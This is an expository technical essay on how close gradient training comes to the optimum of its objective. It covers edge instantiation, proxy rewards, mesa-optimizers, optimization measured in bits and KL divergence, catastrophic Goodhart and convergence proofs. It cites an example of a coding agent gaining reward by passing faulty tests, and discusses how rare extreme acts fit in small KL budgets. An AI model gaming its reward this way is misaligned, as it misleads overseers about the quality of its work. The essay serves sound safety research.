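# How hard gradient training actually optimizes its objective

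## Why it matters how close training comes to an optimum

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers choose an objective, which scores how well the network is doing, and a training algorithm changes the weights in many small steps meant to improve the score. An objective to be lowered is called a loss, and one to be raised is called a reward. How close training comes to the best score that any weights could give is a question in optimization theory. It also matters for AI safety, because some well-known arguments for expecting powerful AI systems to do bizarre or destructive things are based on what a system would be like if it achieved the best possible score.

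### How training changes the weights

Most training uses some form of gradient descent. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight the opposite way:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \text{step size} \times \text{gradient}$$

The step size, or learning rate, is a small number that the developers pick. For example, in a toy network with a single weight $w$ and the loss $(w-3)^2$, the gradient at $w=0$ is −6, so a step size of 0.1 moves $w$ to 0.6 and lowers the loss from 9 to 5.76. The steps shrink as $w$ nears 3, where the gradient is zero. Here $w=3$ is also the global minimum, the setting with the lowest loss, but in general a zero gradient means only that the loss surface is level at that point.

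Computing the exact gradient over a huge dataset for every step would take far too much computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch of the data. As a result, each step points only roughly downhill. Adam, a widely used refinement, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. It moves the weight by the step size times the average gradient divided by the square root of the average squared gradient. Because of this division, a weight whose gradients are always tiny moves about as far per step as one whose gradients are always huge.

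Language models usually go through three stages of gradient training. In pretraining, the network predicts the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text, and the loss is the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually came next. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss on a much smaller set of example responses that show the behaviour the developers want. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, some procedure scores them, and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. In this stage, researchers call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses.

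The score in RL is nearly always a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases passed plus a score from a reward model, typically a second network trained to predict human ratings. If some tests are wrong, the agent gets more reward for passing them than for writing correct code.

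### Edge instantiation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the idea that advanced AI might threaten human existence, was pessimistic about where a gap like that could lead. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* lays out his view at length. It claims that for most goals people might write down or teach, the highest-scoring solution lies at an extreme edge of the space of solutions, where it looks weird to a human or nothing like what was intended.

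The standard illustration began with Bill Hibbard, who suggested using pictures of smiling people to train AIs to have the goal of making humans smile. Yudkowsky replied that the real maximum would be to fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. If the number of smiles sets the score and matter is limited, smaller smiles score higher because more of them fit. Picking the highest-scoring option systematically leads to extremes like this, whereas ambiguity in the word "smile" alone would not reliably do so, since a random smile-like thing might be fairly ordinary.

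Capping the score does not obviously help. Arbital gives the example of an agent that scores 1 if a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. The agent can still raise its probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that optimizing an objective that depends on only some of a system's variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those remaining variables, they may hate the result.

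Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalized and proved this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a human cares about several attributes of the world, a robot's proxy objective includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs among the attributes. If an omitted attribute is above its lowest possible value, the robot can lower it, use the freed resources to raise an included one, and score higher. Every omitted attribute is therefore at its lowest possible value when the robot reaches the optimum.

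Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes (ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content, community well-being) whose squares can sum to at most 100. An even split gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the optimum gives about 7.1 of each of those two and zero diversity and well-being, for a total of about 14.1. On the way to that optimum, the human's total utility rises for a while before it falls.

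Besides leaving out an attribute, a proxy can go wrong by rewarding a means to the goal. In the example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy gives a small reward for a state that is useful only for reaching the real goal, and the policy with the highest average proxy reward stays in that state forever.

The newest formal treatment, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), covers proxies that are correct nearly everywhere. It supposes that researchers can guarantee that an agent's values differ from human values in at most a fraction β of the possible states of the world. If humans rate no state as perfect, a catastrophic agent can meet this condition as soon as β is large enough to permit a single wrong state. In the paper's example, a railway junction has two switches and therefore four states. Humans value them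 at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the crash, 0. The agent agrees on every state except the crash, which it values at 1.

This result shows what errors are possible, but it doesn't estimate how often a proxy would be wrong in such an unlucky place. The guarantee is also weaker when humans regard many states as perfect. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* argues that Russell's point can still apply when the variables mentioned in the objective need only reach ordinary values, because keeping a variable as close as possible to an ordinary target can also be dangerous optimization. Russell's claim about extremes is still only a tendency that depends on certain conditions, and he wrote only that it happens "often".

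### The argument and its weak joint

The route from these observations to a prediction about real systems goes as follows.

1. The optimum of the stated objective is extreme.
2. Training reaches that optimum or comes near it.
3. So the trained system behaves in the extreme way.

The formal results above all concern premise 1 and assume premise 2. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume "Complete Optimization", meaning that the proxy score eventually reaches its highest feasible value, or grows without limit if there is none. Cross and colleagues define catastrophe by what happens as the agent's optimizing power, k, goes to infinity.

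The size of k makes a large difference. The Boltzmann optimizer, one of those Cross and colleagues describe, makes the probability of each state proportional to its starting probability times $e^{k \times \text{value}}$. With the railway numbers, and all four states equally likely at the start, the chance of a crash is 25% at k = 0, 31% at k = 1, 70% at k = 10 and above 99% at k = 50. The agent's values are equally wrong in every case, but average human value falls only from 0.50 to 0.49 at k = 1, while at k = 50 the humans lose almost everything.

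What follows takes premise 1 largely as given and tests premise 2.

### A hill and a spike

A small example shows why premise 2 could fail even when premise 1 is true. Let a network have one weight $w$ between 0 and 10, and let the score, which training tries to raise, be

$$10 - 0.25\,(w-4)^2$$

everywhere except within 0.01 of $w=9$, where it shoots up in a straight line to 100. The landscape is a broad hill of height 10 and a spike ten times as high that takes up 0.2% of the range.

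Exhaustive search tries every setting at intervals of 0.001, about 10,000 in all, and finds the spike. Gradient steps can instead start at $w=1$ and move uphill with a step size of 0.4. The slope there is 1.5, so the first step moves $w$ to 1.6. Each later step closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 4, and after twenty steps $w$ is about 3.97 and the score is within a thousandth of 10. More steps would only bring $w$ closer to 4, because the slope on the hill carries no information about the spike. Starting at $w=8$, right beside the spike, also leads to 4, because the score there rises towards 4.

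Even a run that happened to begin inside the spike would probably lose it. The slope there is nearly 10,000, and a step size of 0.4 would throw the weight thousands of units out of range. Adam would tame the length of the jump to around 0.4, which is still far more than the width of the spike. (Steepness around an optimum, its sharpness, turns out to matter in real networks as well.)

Exhaustive search, however, takes too much computation. Ten weights at the same spacing have about 10^40 possible settings, and large language models have billions of weights. An argument that treats training as a search through all possible networks for the best one is therefore based on a procedure that nobody can run.

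The example is deliberately constructed so that the extreme solution is an isolated optimum, a high-scoring solution that no path of small improvements reaches from where training starts. Many extreme solutions may not be isolated in this way. In the smiling-faces story, making the faces slightly smaller and more numerous always improves the score slightly, all the way down to molecular faces. The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also reaches its bad outcome through continuous small changes.

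An obstacle that blocks the way in one dimension may also have ways around it in a landscape with billions of dimensions. *Optimization for deep learning* (Sun, 2020), an overview of the theory, lists as an open puzzle why training is tractable at all on surfaces that are not one simple bowl. Premise 2 could therefore still hold despite the picture of the hill, depending on whether the landscape has improving paths to the extreme solutions.

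### Three meanings of "reaching the optimum"

Writers on this subject often run together three things that can come apart.

One optimum is the lowest possible loss on the training data. Gradient descent works directly on this loss, and developers can see its value. A network may reach the optimum by memorizing the data and then do badly on new data.

Another kind of optimum is the policy that would collect the most reward in every situation, including ones that never came up in training. Edge instantiation arguments are usually about this kind of optimum, since tiling the universe with smiley faces is not an option in any training run. A perfect training score doesn't show that a policy is optimal in this sense, because many policies can share that score and behave differently outside training.

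The last is a trained model that itself searches for high-scoring plans. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced the terms "base optimizer" for the learning algorithm, which searches through possible weights, and "mesa-optimizer" for a network that searches through possible plans according to an objective of its own. The two searches can have different objectives, and one can be weak while the other is strong.

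Ordinary reward training can produce a network that searches, at least on a small scale. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing four boxes onto four targets, without being given an explicit model of the game to plan with. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the agent's internal activity and could decode, square by square, where it was going to push each box. They watched it extend routes forward from boxes and backward from targets, and drop a promising route that turned out to be blocked. When they altered the internal plan, the agent's behaviour changed to match. Its search covers only one 8-by-8 board at a time, so the result doesn't suggest a drive towards weird extremes.

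This matters for how much a failure of premise 2 would prove. The formal models do not include gradient descent. Their agents search over states of the world and correspond to a finished mesa-optimizer in use. Training could stop well short of its optimum and still produce a model that pursues some goal very hard. Evidence about gradient descent therefore bears more on which behaviour and goals training instills than on what a capable planner does with a goal once it has one.

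*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* disputes this step of the argument. It describes the loss as a chisel that shapes the network step by step, and argues that the finished network need not aim to minimize the loss, just as a statue need not look like the chisel. The essay also conjectures that edge instantiation is an artifact of assuming agents that aim at high marks from an evaluator, but says it does not defend that claim there.

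### Who believes premise 2

Fewer people defend premise 2 literally than one might expect. According to the essay on behavioral selection, AIs are "unlikely to be trained to optimal behavior", and many current models probably finish RL without learning certain tricks that would raise their reward, because they never tried them during training.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, made a similar argument in AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), a podcast interview. He compared reasoning from perfectly rational agents to designing a train by asking what happens near the speed of light. He also gave the example of dogs, which breeders have selected for a long time. In some abstract sense that selection rewards a dog that takes over the world, but nobody worries about this because breeding didn't push dogs' motivations in that direction.

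The dog comparison is weaker than it looks because no dog was ever able to take over anything, so breeders never had the chance to reward a step in that direction. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a similar objection. He argued that if a person can think of a strategy that would score well, a more capable system presumably can too, and training would then favour using it. Ngo replied that what matters is whether a messy process of gradient descent on many data points gives the system motives to use the strategy, not whether the system knows it.

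He warned just as firmly against the opposite mistake. He said that some proposals for safe AI only redirect optimization pressure, leaving it other ways to cause the same trouble, and that a highly competent system must have been under some pressure to achieve things over long periods.

The remaining disagreement is about how much training optimizes. Saying that training reaches the optimum, or that it comes nowhere near it, is not much use without a scale. Cross and colleagues' k does not supply one, because its definition does not tie it to a number of gradient steps or a quantity of data. The usual candidates are bits of selection and KL divergence, which compare a trained policy with the one it started from.

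## Measuring optimization in bits and KL divergence

Yudkowsky proposed a scale for optimization in two essays from 2008, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. Rank all the possible outcomes from worst to best and find the share of them that are at least as good as the one the process reached. The negative base-2 logarithm of that share is the power of the process in bits:

$$\text{bits} = -\log_2(\text{share of outcomes at least as good})$$

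If there are eight equally likely outcomes and a process reaches the second best, the share of outcomes at least as good is 2/8, which gives 2 bits. Reaching a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits. The number of bits is also the base-2 logarithm of the average number of random tries needed to do at least as well, so researchers often speak of bits of selection.

A process can achieve many bits of optimization and still be far from the optimum, so a large number of bits does not show that training comes near the best possible score. Yudkowsky's example is the design of a Toyota Corolla. Faster and safer cars are possible, but almost no arrangement of the same atoms is a car, so the design still represents many bits of optimization.

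The toy landscape with a broad hill and a narrow spike illustrates this. Exhaustive search over about 10,000 settings of the weight finds the single best one, at the tip of the spike, which counts as 13.3 bits of optimization. Gradient steps end at the top of the hill, where the score is a tenth as high. Only 20 settings score at least as well as the hilltop (the hilltop itself and 19 inside the spike), so reaching it counts as 9 bits, about two thirds of what exhaustive search achieves.

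### Objections to counting bits

*How to measure optimisation power* objects to this kind of mismatch. Bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's, but only slightly better, is "not one to fear". A reply in the comments attributes this to the problem rather than the measure, because if half of all solutions already score at least 0.99 out of 1, another 100 bits cannot achieve much for any optimizer. That seems right, but it means that nobody can infer consequences from bits without knowing how the scores are distributed.

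Bits also don't measure the effort of the search. Another commenter compares subtraction with finding truth values that satisfy a logical formula, which can be extremely hard. The two problems could be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, and solving either would then count for the same number of bits. Yudkowsky suggested dividing the bits by the resources used if the aim is to measure intelligence. But the undivided figure is more relevant to whether training reaches extreme solutions, because an inefficient search can still find them.

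Choosing the base distribution is a bigger problem. The share of outcomes depends on how likely each outcome would be without any optimization, and it may not be obvious what those probabilities should be. Suppose only one 20-token answer to a question is correct (a token is a word or word fragment) and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Giving the correct answer takes 312 bits of optimization relative to picking tokens at random, but only 3 bits relative to a pretrained model that already gives it one time in eight.

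For RL fine-tuning, the natural baseline is the model just before RL began, so the bits measure only what RL added. Pretraining has no such baseline, so one option is to estimate how often randomly drawn weights would behave in nearly the same way as the trained ones, which is the idea behind local volume.

### Attempts at a better measure

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* reviews two alternatives that use the size of the utilities as well as their order. One measures utility from the worst possible outcome and calculates the fraction of the default distribution's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This fraction depends on the worst outcome, even if that outcome has zero probability. Adding a terrible enough outcome makes all the others almost equally good by comparison, so the fraction approaches the default probability of doing at least as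 well. The measure then approaches Yudkowsky's, which uses only the order of the utilities.

John Wentworth's approach turns the utility function into a probability distribution, in which each outcome's probability is proportional to 2 to the power of its utility. Maximizing expected utility is then equivalent to minimizing the cross-entropy between the actual outcomes and that distribution. But an extra bit on this scale is an extra unit of utility, and utility has no natural unit. Doubling every utility doubles the number of bits.

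A follow-up, *Optimisation Measures*, helps explain why a better definition is hard to find. It lists six reasonable requirements and proves that any measure satisfying all of them is expected utility, shifted and rescaled. For example, an action with higher expected utility should count as more optimization, and rescaling the utilities should change nothing. Yudkowsky's measure violates the first of these. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, an action that always yields 3 has a higher expected utility than a coin flip between 0 and 4, which averages 2. But the measure gives the coin flip 0.79 bits and the better action only 0.58.

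The same post presents a proposal from Scott Garrabrant that drops the requirement that the figure for a gamble be the average of the figures for its outcomes. He measures optimization as the smallest change to the default distribution that would achieve at least as much expected utility. The post measures that change with KL divergence, which is also the usual measure in language model fine-tuning.

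### KL divergence

Let $\pi_0$ be the policy before training and $\pi$ the policy afterwards. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between them is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

For each response $y$, the logarithm measures how much more probable training has made it, and the sum averages this over the trained policy's responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If a fair coin turns into one that always lands heads, the KL is log 2, which is about 0.69 nats or exactly 1 bit. The order of the two policies matters, and Garrabrant's measure puts the default distribution first instead.

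OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* treats KL as a measure of how much optimization a policy has undergone. Suppose a new policy draws responses from the old one until it gets one in the top thousandth. Each response in that group becomes 1,000 times as probable and the rest are never given, so the KL is log 1,000. This is about 6.9 nats or 10 bits, which matches Yudkowsky's figure for hitting a one-in-a-thousand target.

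### The KL of best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, a model produces n responses and a scoring procedure selects the best. This doesn't change the weights, but it creates a new policy with a KL divergence from the original.

To derive it, give every response a rank $u$ between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), equal to the fraction of the old policy's responses that score lower. If there are no ties, $u$ is uniformly distributed under the old policy. The best of n responses ranks below $u$ only if all n of them do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. Best-of-n changes how often each rank comes up and nothing else. The KL is therefore

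$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\log n+(n-1)\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log u\,du$$

The integral on the right equals $-1/n$, which leaves

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

| n | log₂ n, in bits | KL, in nats | KL, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 64 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| 60,000 | 15.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

For large n, the KL is one nat (1.44 bits) less than the logarithm of n, because the best of n draws does not always land in the top 1/n of the distribution. For example, the best of 1,000 draws misses the top thousandth about 37% of the time.

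Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound on the KL, although it was commonly believed to be exact. The KL can be much smaller than the formula gives when the same response is likely to come up more than once. For a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, the KL cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n, while the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. The formula is close to exact if n² times the probability of the likeliest response is far below 1. This condition often holds for long free-form answers, but it does not hold for answers to yes-or-no questions.

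Optimizing hard with best-of-n takes a very large number of samples, because KL divergence grows only logarithmically with n. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats in settings such as summarization before the true objective began to fall, and that matching this with best-of-n would take about 60,000 samples per answer.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that RL used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, such as using some phrases more often, and these changes also add to the KL. Ten nats of KL from RL may therefore reflect much less selection for reward than ten nats from best-of-n.

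### How much reward a KL budget can buy

KL does at least limit the improvement if the rewards are well behaved. If the rewards of the old policy's responses follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $s$, a policy within $K$ nats of the old one can gain at most $s\sqrt{2K}$ in average reward. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a short proof.

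It starts from an inequality that holds for any function $f$ of the response:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f]\le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{f}\right]$$

The average of $e^f$ under the old policy equals the average of $e^{f-\log(\pi/\pi_0)}$ under the new one. The inequality follows because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms.

Now let $f=t(r-\mu)$, where $r$ is the reward and $t$ is any positive number. For a Gaussian, the last term equals $t^2s^2/2$. Dividing everything by $t$ gives

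$$\text{gain}\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{ts^2}{2}$$

This holds for every positive $t$, so the best bound comes from minimizing the right-hand side over $t$. The minimum is at $t=\sqrt{2K}/s$, where the right-hand side equals $s\sqrt{2K}$.

A KL divergence of 10 nats can therefore raise the average reward by at most 4.5 standard deviations. Best-of-n comes close to this limit, since the best of 60,000 Gaussian draws averages about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. Because of the square root, doubling the gain takes four times the KL. A gain of 9 standard deviations needs about 40 nats, which would take best-of-n about 6 × 10^17 samples. If rewards were simply Gaussian, a modest KL limit would keep policies far from any optimum dozens of standard deviations above the mean.

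The policy that reaches the ceiling exactly multiplies the old probability of each response by $e^{tr}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. This is the Boltzmann optimizer from the railway example, with $t$ in the role of the optimizing power k, so KL provides the scale that k lacked. In that example, k = 1 corresponds to 0.02 nats, k = 10 to 0.66 and k = 50 to 1.35. A near-certain crash requires so little KL there because the crash was initially one of four equally likely states. The same crash would require about 28 nats if the starting policy caused it once in 10^12 tries. A KL figure is therefore hard to interpret as a safety margin without knowing how rare the bad outcomes were at the start.

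### Heavy-tailed rewards

The proof used the Gaussian assumption only to keep the average of $e^{t(r-\mu)}$ finite. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of very high values falls more slowly than any exponential, so that average is infinite for every positive $t$ and there is no ceiling.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved how badly this can go. If the proxy rewards under the old policy are heavy-tailed, then for any target reward, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget. Their construction leaves the old policy almost unchanged but raises the probability of rewards above some enormous threshold $t$ (here a reward, not the multiplier in the previous proof) to $c/t$. The average reward then rises by roughly $c$ or more. The KL cost is at most about

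$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\text{old probability of exceeding }t}$$

With heavy tails, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. But with Gaussian tails, the logarithm grows like $t^2$, so the KL divergence increases with the threshold.

For example, suppose the old policy's chance of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$ for any $t$ of at least 1, so its average reward is 1.5. A new policy raises the chance of a reward above 10,000 from 10^-12 to 0.001. Those rewards average 15,000, so the overall average rises by about 15, to 16.5, with a KL divergence from the old policy of 0.02 nats. With Gaussian rewards of the same standard deviation, a divergence of 0.02 nats could raise the average by at most 0.17. If the threshold is a million instead and the new probability is 0.00001, the average still rises by about 15, but the divergence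 is 0.0003 nats.

If those enormous rewards come from errors in the proxy, the true value of the policy's behaviour may not improve at all. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models and mostly did not find them. When the reward model Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the scores looked roughly Gaussian, although its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They then used an algorithm to search for token sequences with unusually high scores. Llama would almost never write such a sequence, so a policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama. The policy's average reward would be less than 0.03 points higher than Llama's.

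This is moderately good news, though it covers only two reward models and one search method. A reward with a fixed maximum, such as the share of tests passed, cannot produce an unbounded gain either. But some quantities that developers may want to reward are heavy-tailed, such as the profits of a stock-trading agent, one of the paper's examples. Clipping the profits would remove the tail, but the size of gains or losses beyond the limit would then no longer affect the agent's reward.

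The theorem shows that such policies exist within a small KL, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that when RL maximizes reward minus a KL penalty, both the reward and the KL are more likely to grow large.

### Rare acts within a small budget

Even without heavy tails, a small KL is compatible with extreme behaviour as long as the behaviour is infrequent. Suppose that the old policy performs some act with probability $q$ and the new one with probability $p$, and that nothing else changes. The KL is

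$$p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

For $q=10^{-12}$ and $p=0.01$, the first term is 0.23 and the second is −0.01, for a total of 0.22 nats. The act is now ten billion times as likely, but the KL is smaller than that of best-of-4 sampling. A system that gives a million responses a day would go from performing the act once every million days to 10,000 times a day. With a KL budget of 10 nats, the policy could perform the act in 39% of its responses.

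KL is an average over responses, so a huge change in a small fraction of them adds little to it. Gao and colleagues note more generally that tiny but well-targeted changes could substantially alter a policy's behaviour within a small KL budget.

Best-of-n cannot do this. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the distance between the best-of-n policy and the old policy in Rényi divergences, some of which give much more weight to large increases in probability than KL does. For the most extreme of these divergences, the bound is log n, which means that no response becomes more than n times as likely. Best-of-60,000 could raise the act's probability from 10^-12 to at most 6 × 10^-8. An RL policy at the same 10 nats has no such limit, which is another reason not to treat equal KLs as equally safe.

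*Correlated Proxies* (2024) recommends replacing the KL penalty with one based on chi-squared divergence, and this might help. Chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio instead of its logarithm, then subtracts 1. It is about 30,000 for best-of-60,000 and 100 million for raising the rare act to 1%. KL ranks them in the opposite order, at 10 nats for best-of-60,000 and 0.22 nats for the rare act.

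Other substitutes are worse than KL. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. The rare act at 1% would use only 0.01 of the maximum distance of 1. A limit on total variation can also allow acts that the old policy would never perform, whereas a finite limit on KL excludes them because $p/q$ is infinite when $q$ is zero.

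That exclusion gives little protection in practice, since language models normally assign a tiny probability to every possible sequence of tokens. According to the paper, the protection is especially weak after an event that has never happened before, because an ideal imitator of human behaviour has to stay uncertain about what people would do next. If the event is simple to describe, the imitator assigns meaningful probability to simple but bad policies that begin at that point, and an RL agent can then switch to one of them with a modest increase in KL.

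## Whether gradient descent reaches the lowest training loss

Premise 2 is that training reaches the optimum or comes near it. The narrowest version of this premise is that gradient descent finds weights with the lowest possible loss on the training data. It often does for image classifiers of ordinary size, even when the data contain no pattern to learn.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, took CIFAR10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. They trained several standard networks on these labels with SGD, using the same settings as for the true labels. A small version of the Inception architecture, with 1.6 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on the training images, and every other network passed 99%. All the networks scored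 about 10% on new images, the same as guessing. Fitting the random labels took longer than fitting the true ones by only a small constant factor.

On ImageNet, with 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels without retuning. The one failure on CIFAR10 was AlexNet, an older architecture, which did not converge on random labels when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

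Random guessing would get all 50,000 CIFAR10 labels right with a probability of about 1 in 2^166,000. Fitting every label therefore counts as about 166,000 bits of optimization on Yudkowsky's scale, which is an enormous amount, even though the result is a lookup table.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the result surprised people. If these networks could in effect express only simple patterns, their training error on random labels would have been high. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with a little over 100,000 weights can represent any labelling of 50,000 such images. Their proof shows that weights fitting the labels exist, but it doesn't explain why gradient descent finds them.

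### Gradient descent in a quadratic bowl

The explanation starts from the simplest possible loss, $\tfrac12 h w^2$, where $w$ is the distance from the minimum and $h$ is the curvature. The gradient is $hw$, so each step multiplies $w$ by (1 − step size × $h$), and after $t$ steps

$$\text{remaining error} = (1-\text{step size}\times h)^t \times \text{initial error}$$

With a step size of 0.1 and 100 steps, the outcome depends heavily on the curvature:

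| Curvature h | Error remaining after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 99% |

A bowl with many weights has many such directions, and the formula applies to each separately. By the time gradient descent has removed nearly all the error along the direction with $h=1$, it has barely reduced the error along the one with $h=0.001$, which would need about 46,000 steps to lose 99% of its error. Larger steps don't always help, because they can make the error grow along directions with high curvature. At a step size of 0.1, the error grows with every step along any direction with curvature above 20.

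The directions that training has not finished optimizing add little to the loss. An error of 1 along the direction with $h=0.001$ adds only 0.0005, compared with 0.5 for the same error where $h=1$. A training run can therefore reach a nearly optimal loss while many combinations of its weights have barely moved from their initial values.

### Why very wide networks reach zero loss

The loss of a real network is not a convex quadratic function of its weights, so *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) tracks the network's predictions instead.

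The network has one hidden layer of $m$ units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the input and applies ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. To make a prediction, the network multiplies each unit's output by a fixed random sign, adds the results, and divides by $\sqrt m$. Training adjusts the hidden weights to lower the squared error on $n$ examples.

Let $e_k$ be the list of the $n$ errors after $k$ steps. For small steps,

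$$e_{k+1}\approx(I-\text{step size}\times H_k)\,e_k$$

This has the same form as the formula for a quadratic, with a matrix in place of the curvature. The entry of $H_k$ for examples $i$ and $j$ measures how much correcting the error on $j$ shifts the prediction on $i$. It equals the inner product of the two inputs times the fraction of hidden units active on both. If the smallest eigenvalue of $H_k$ stays above some positive number, every component of the error shrinks by at least a fixed fraction per step, and the loss falls geometrically to zero.

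The rest of the proof shows that the eigenvalue does stay positive.

1. At the start, the weights are random and the units are numerous, so $H_0$ is close to a fixed matrix that depends only on the inputs. The smallest eigenvalue of that matrix, $\lambda_0$, is positive as long as no two inputs are parallel.
2. The weights affect $H_k$ only through which units are active on which examples. A unit switches on or off for an example only when its weighted sum crosses zero, and few random units start close to zero. If no unit's weights move further than a small multiple of $\lambda_0/n^2$, the smallest eigenvalue remains at least $\lambda_0/2$.
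3. Geometrically shrinking errors produce geometrically shrinking steps, so the total distance that any unit travels is finite. It is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt m$, because in a wide network many tiny coordinated movements add up to a large change in the prediction. Quadrupling the width halves the limit.
4. For large enough $m$, the distance in step 3 is smaller than the distance allowed in step 2. The weights then cannot leave the region where the errors shrink, because the errors would have to stop shrinking first, and they don't while the weights are inside.

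The loss after $k$ steps is therefore at most $(1-\text{step size}\times\lambda_0/2)^k$ times the initial loss. The labels can be any numbers of bounded size, including random ones. In simulations with 1,000 random inputs and random labels, wider networks converged faster, their weights moved less, and fewer of their units switched, as the proof predicts.

But the theorem requires the width $m$ to be of the order of $n^6$, which for 50,000 images is about 10^28 hidden units, even before counting the other factors. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended the argument to many layers and reduced the power to $n^4$, which is still about 6 × 10^18 units per layer. The required width also grows with depth, exponentially for plain networks but only polynomially for residual networks (ResNets), in which each layer adds its output to that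 of the layer before. The paper lists other limits: the theorem covers exact gradients and not SGD, and it concerns only the training loss.

### Realistic sizes and transformers

Real networks fit their data at a tiny fraction of these widths. Kawaguchi and Huang (2019), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*, trained a standard 18-layer ResNet with 11 million weights to 100% accuracy on several datasets of 50,000 or more examples, including one of pure noise with random labels. They write that earlier theories for deep networks required at least $n^8$ weights for $n$ training examples, which is about 4 × 10^37 weights for 50,000 examples.

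They then proved that the number of weights needs to grow only in proportion to the number of examples, up to logarithmic factors. No theorem covering every dataset can do much better, because $n$ examples with $q$ output numbers each impose $nq$ conditions on the weights.

The proof relies on setting the step size to zero for every layer except the last. The frozen random layers turn each of the $n$ inputs into a list of numbers. If the last hidden layer has at least $n$ units, these lists are almost certain to be linearly independent, so for any labels there are output weights that fit them exactly. Finding those weights is a convex problem, which has no poor local minima. This makes zero loss at realistic sizes much less surprising, but it is little evidence about ordinary training, in which all the layers change.

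*Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks* (Chatterjee, 2026) gives another proof that does not require large widths. It works for a network of any fixed width and depth, provided that the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many input dimensions as examples. Training must also start with zero weights in the first layer, positive weights in the middle layers and large weights at the end. Chatterjee states that the proof gives no guarantee for typical deep learning, where examples far outnumber input dimensions.

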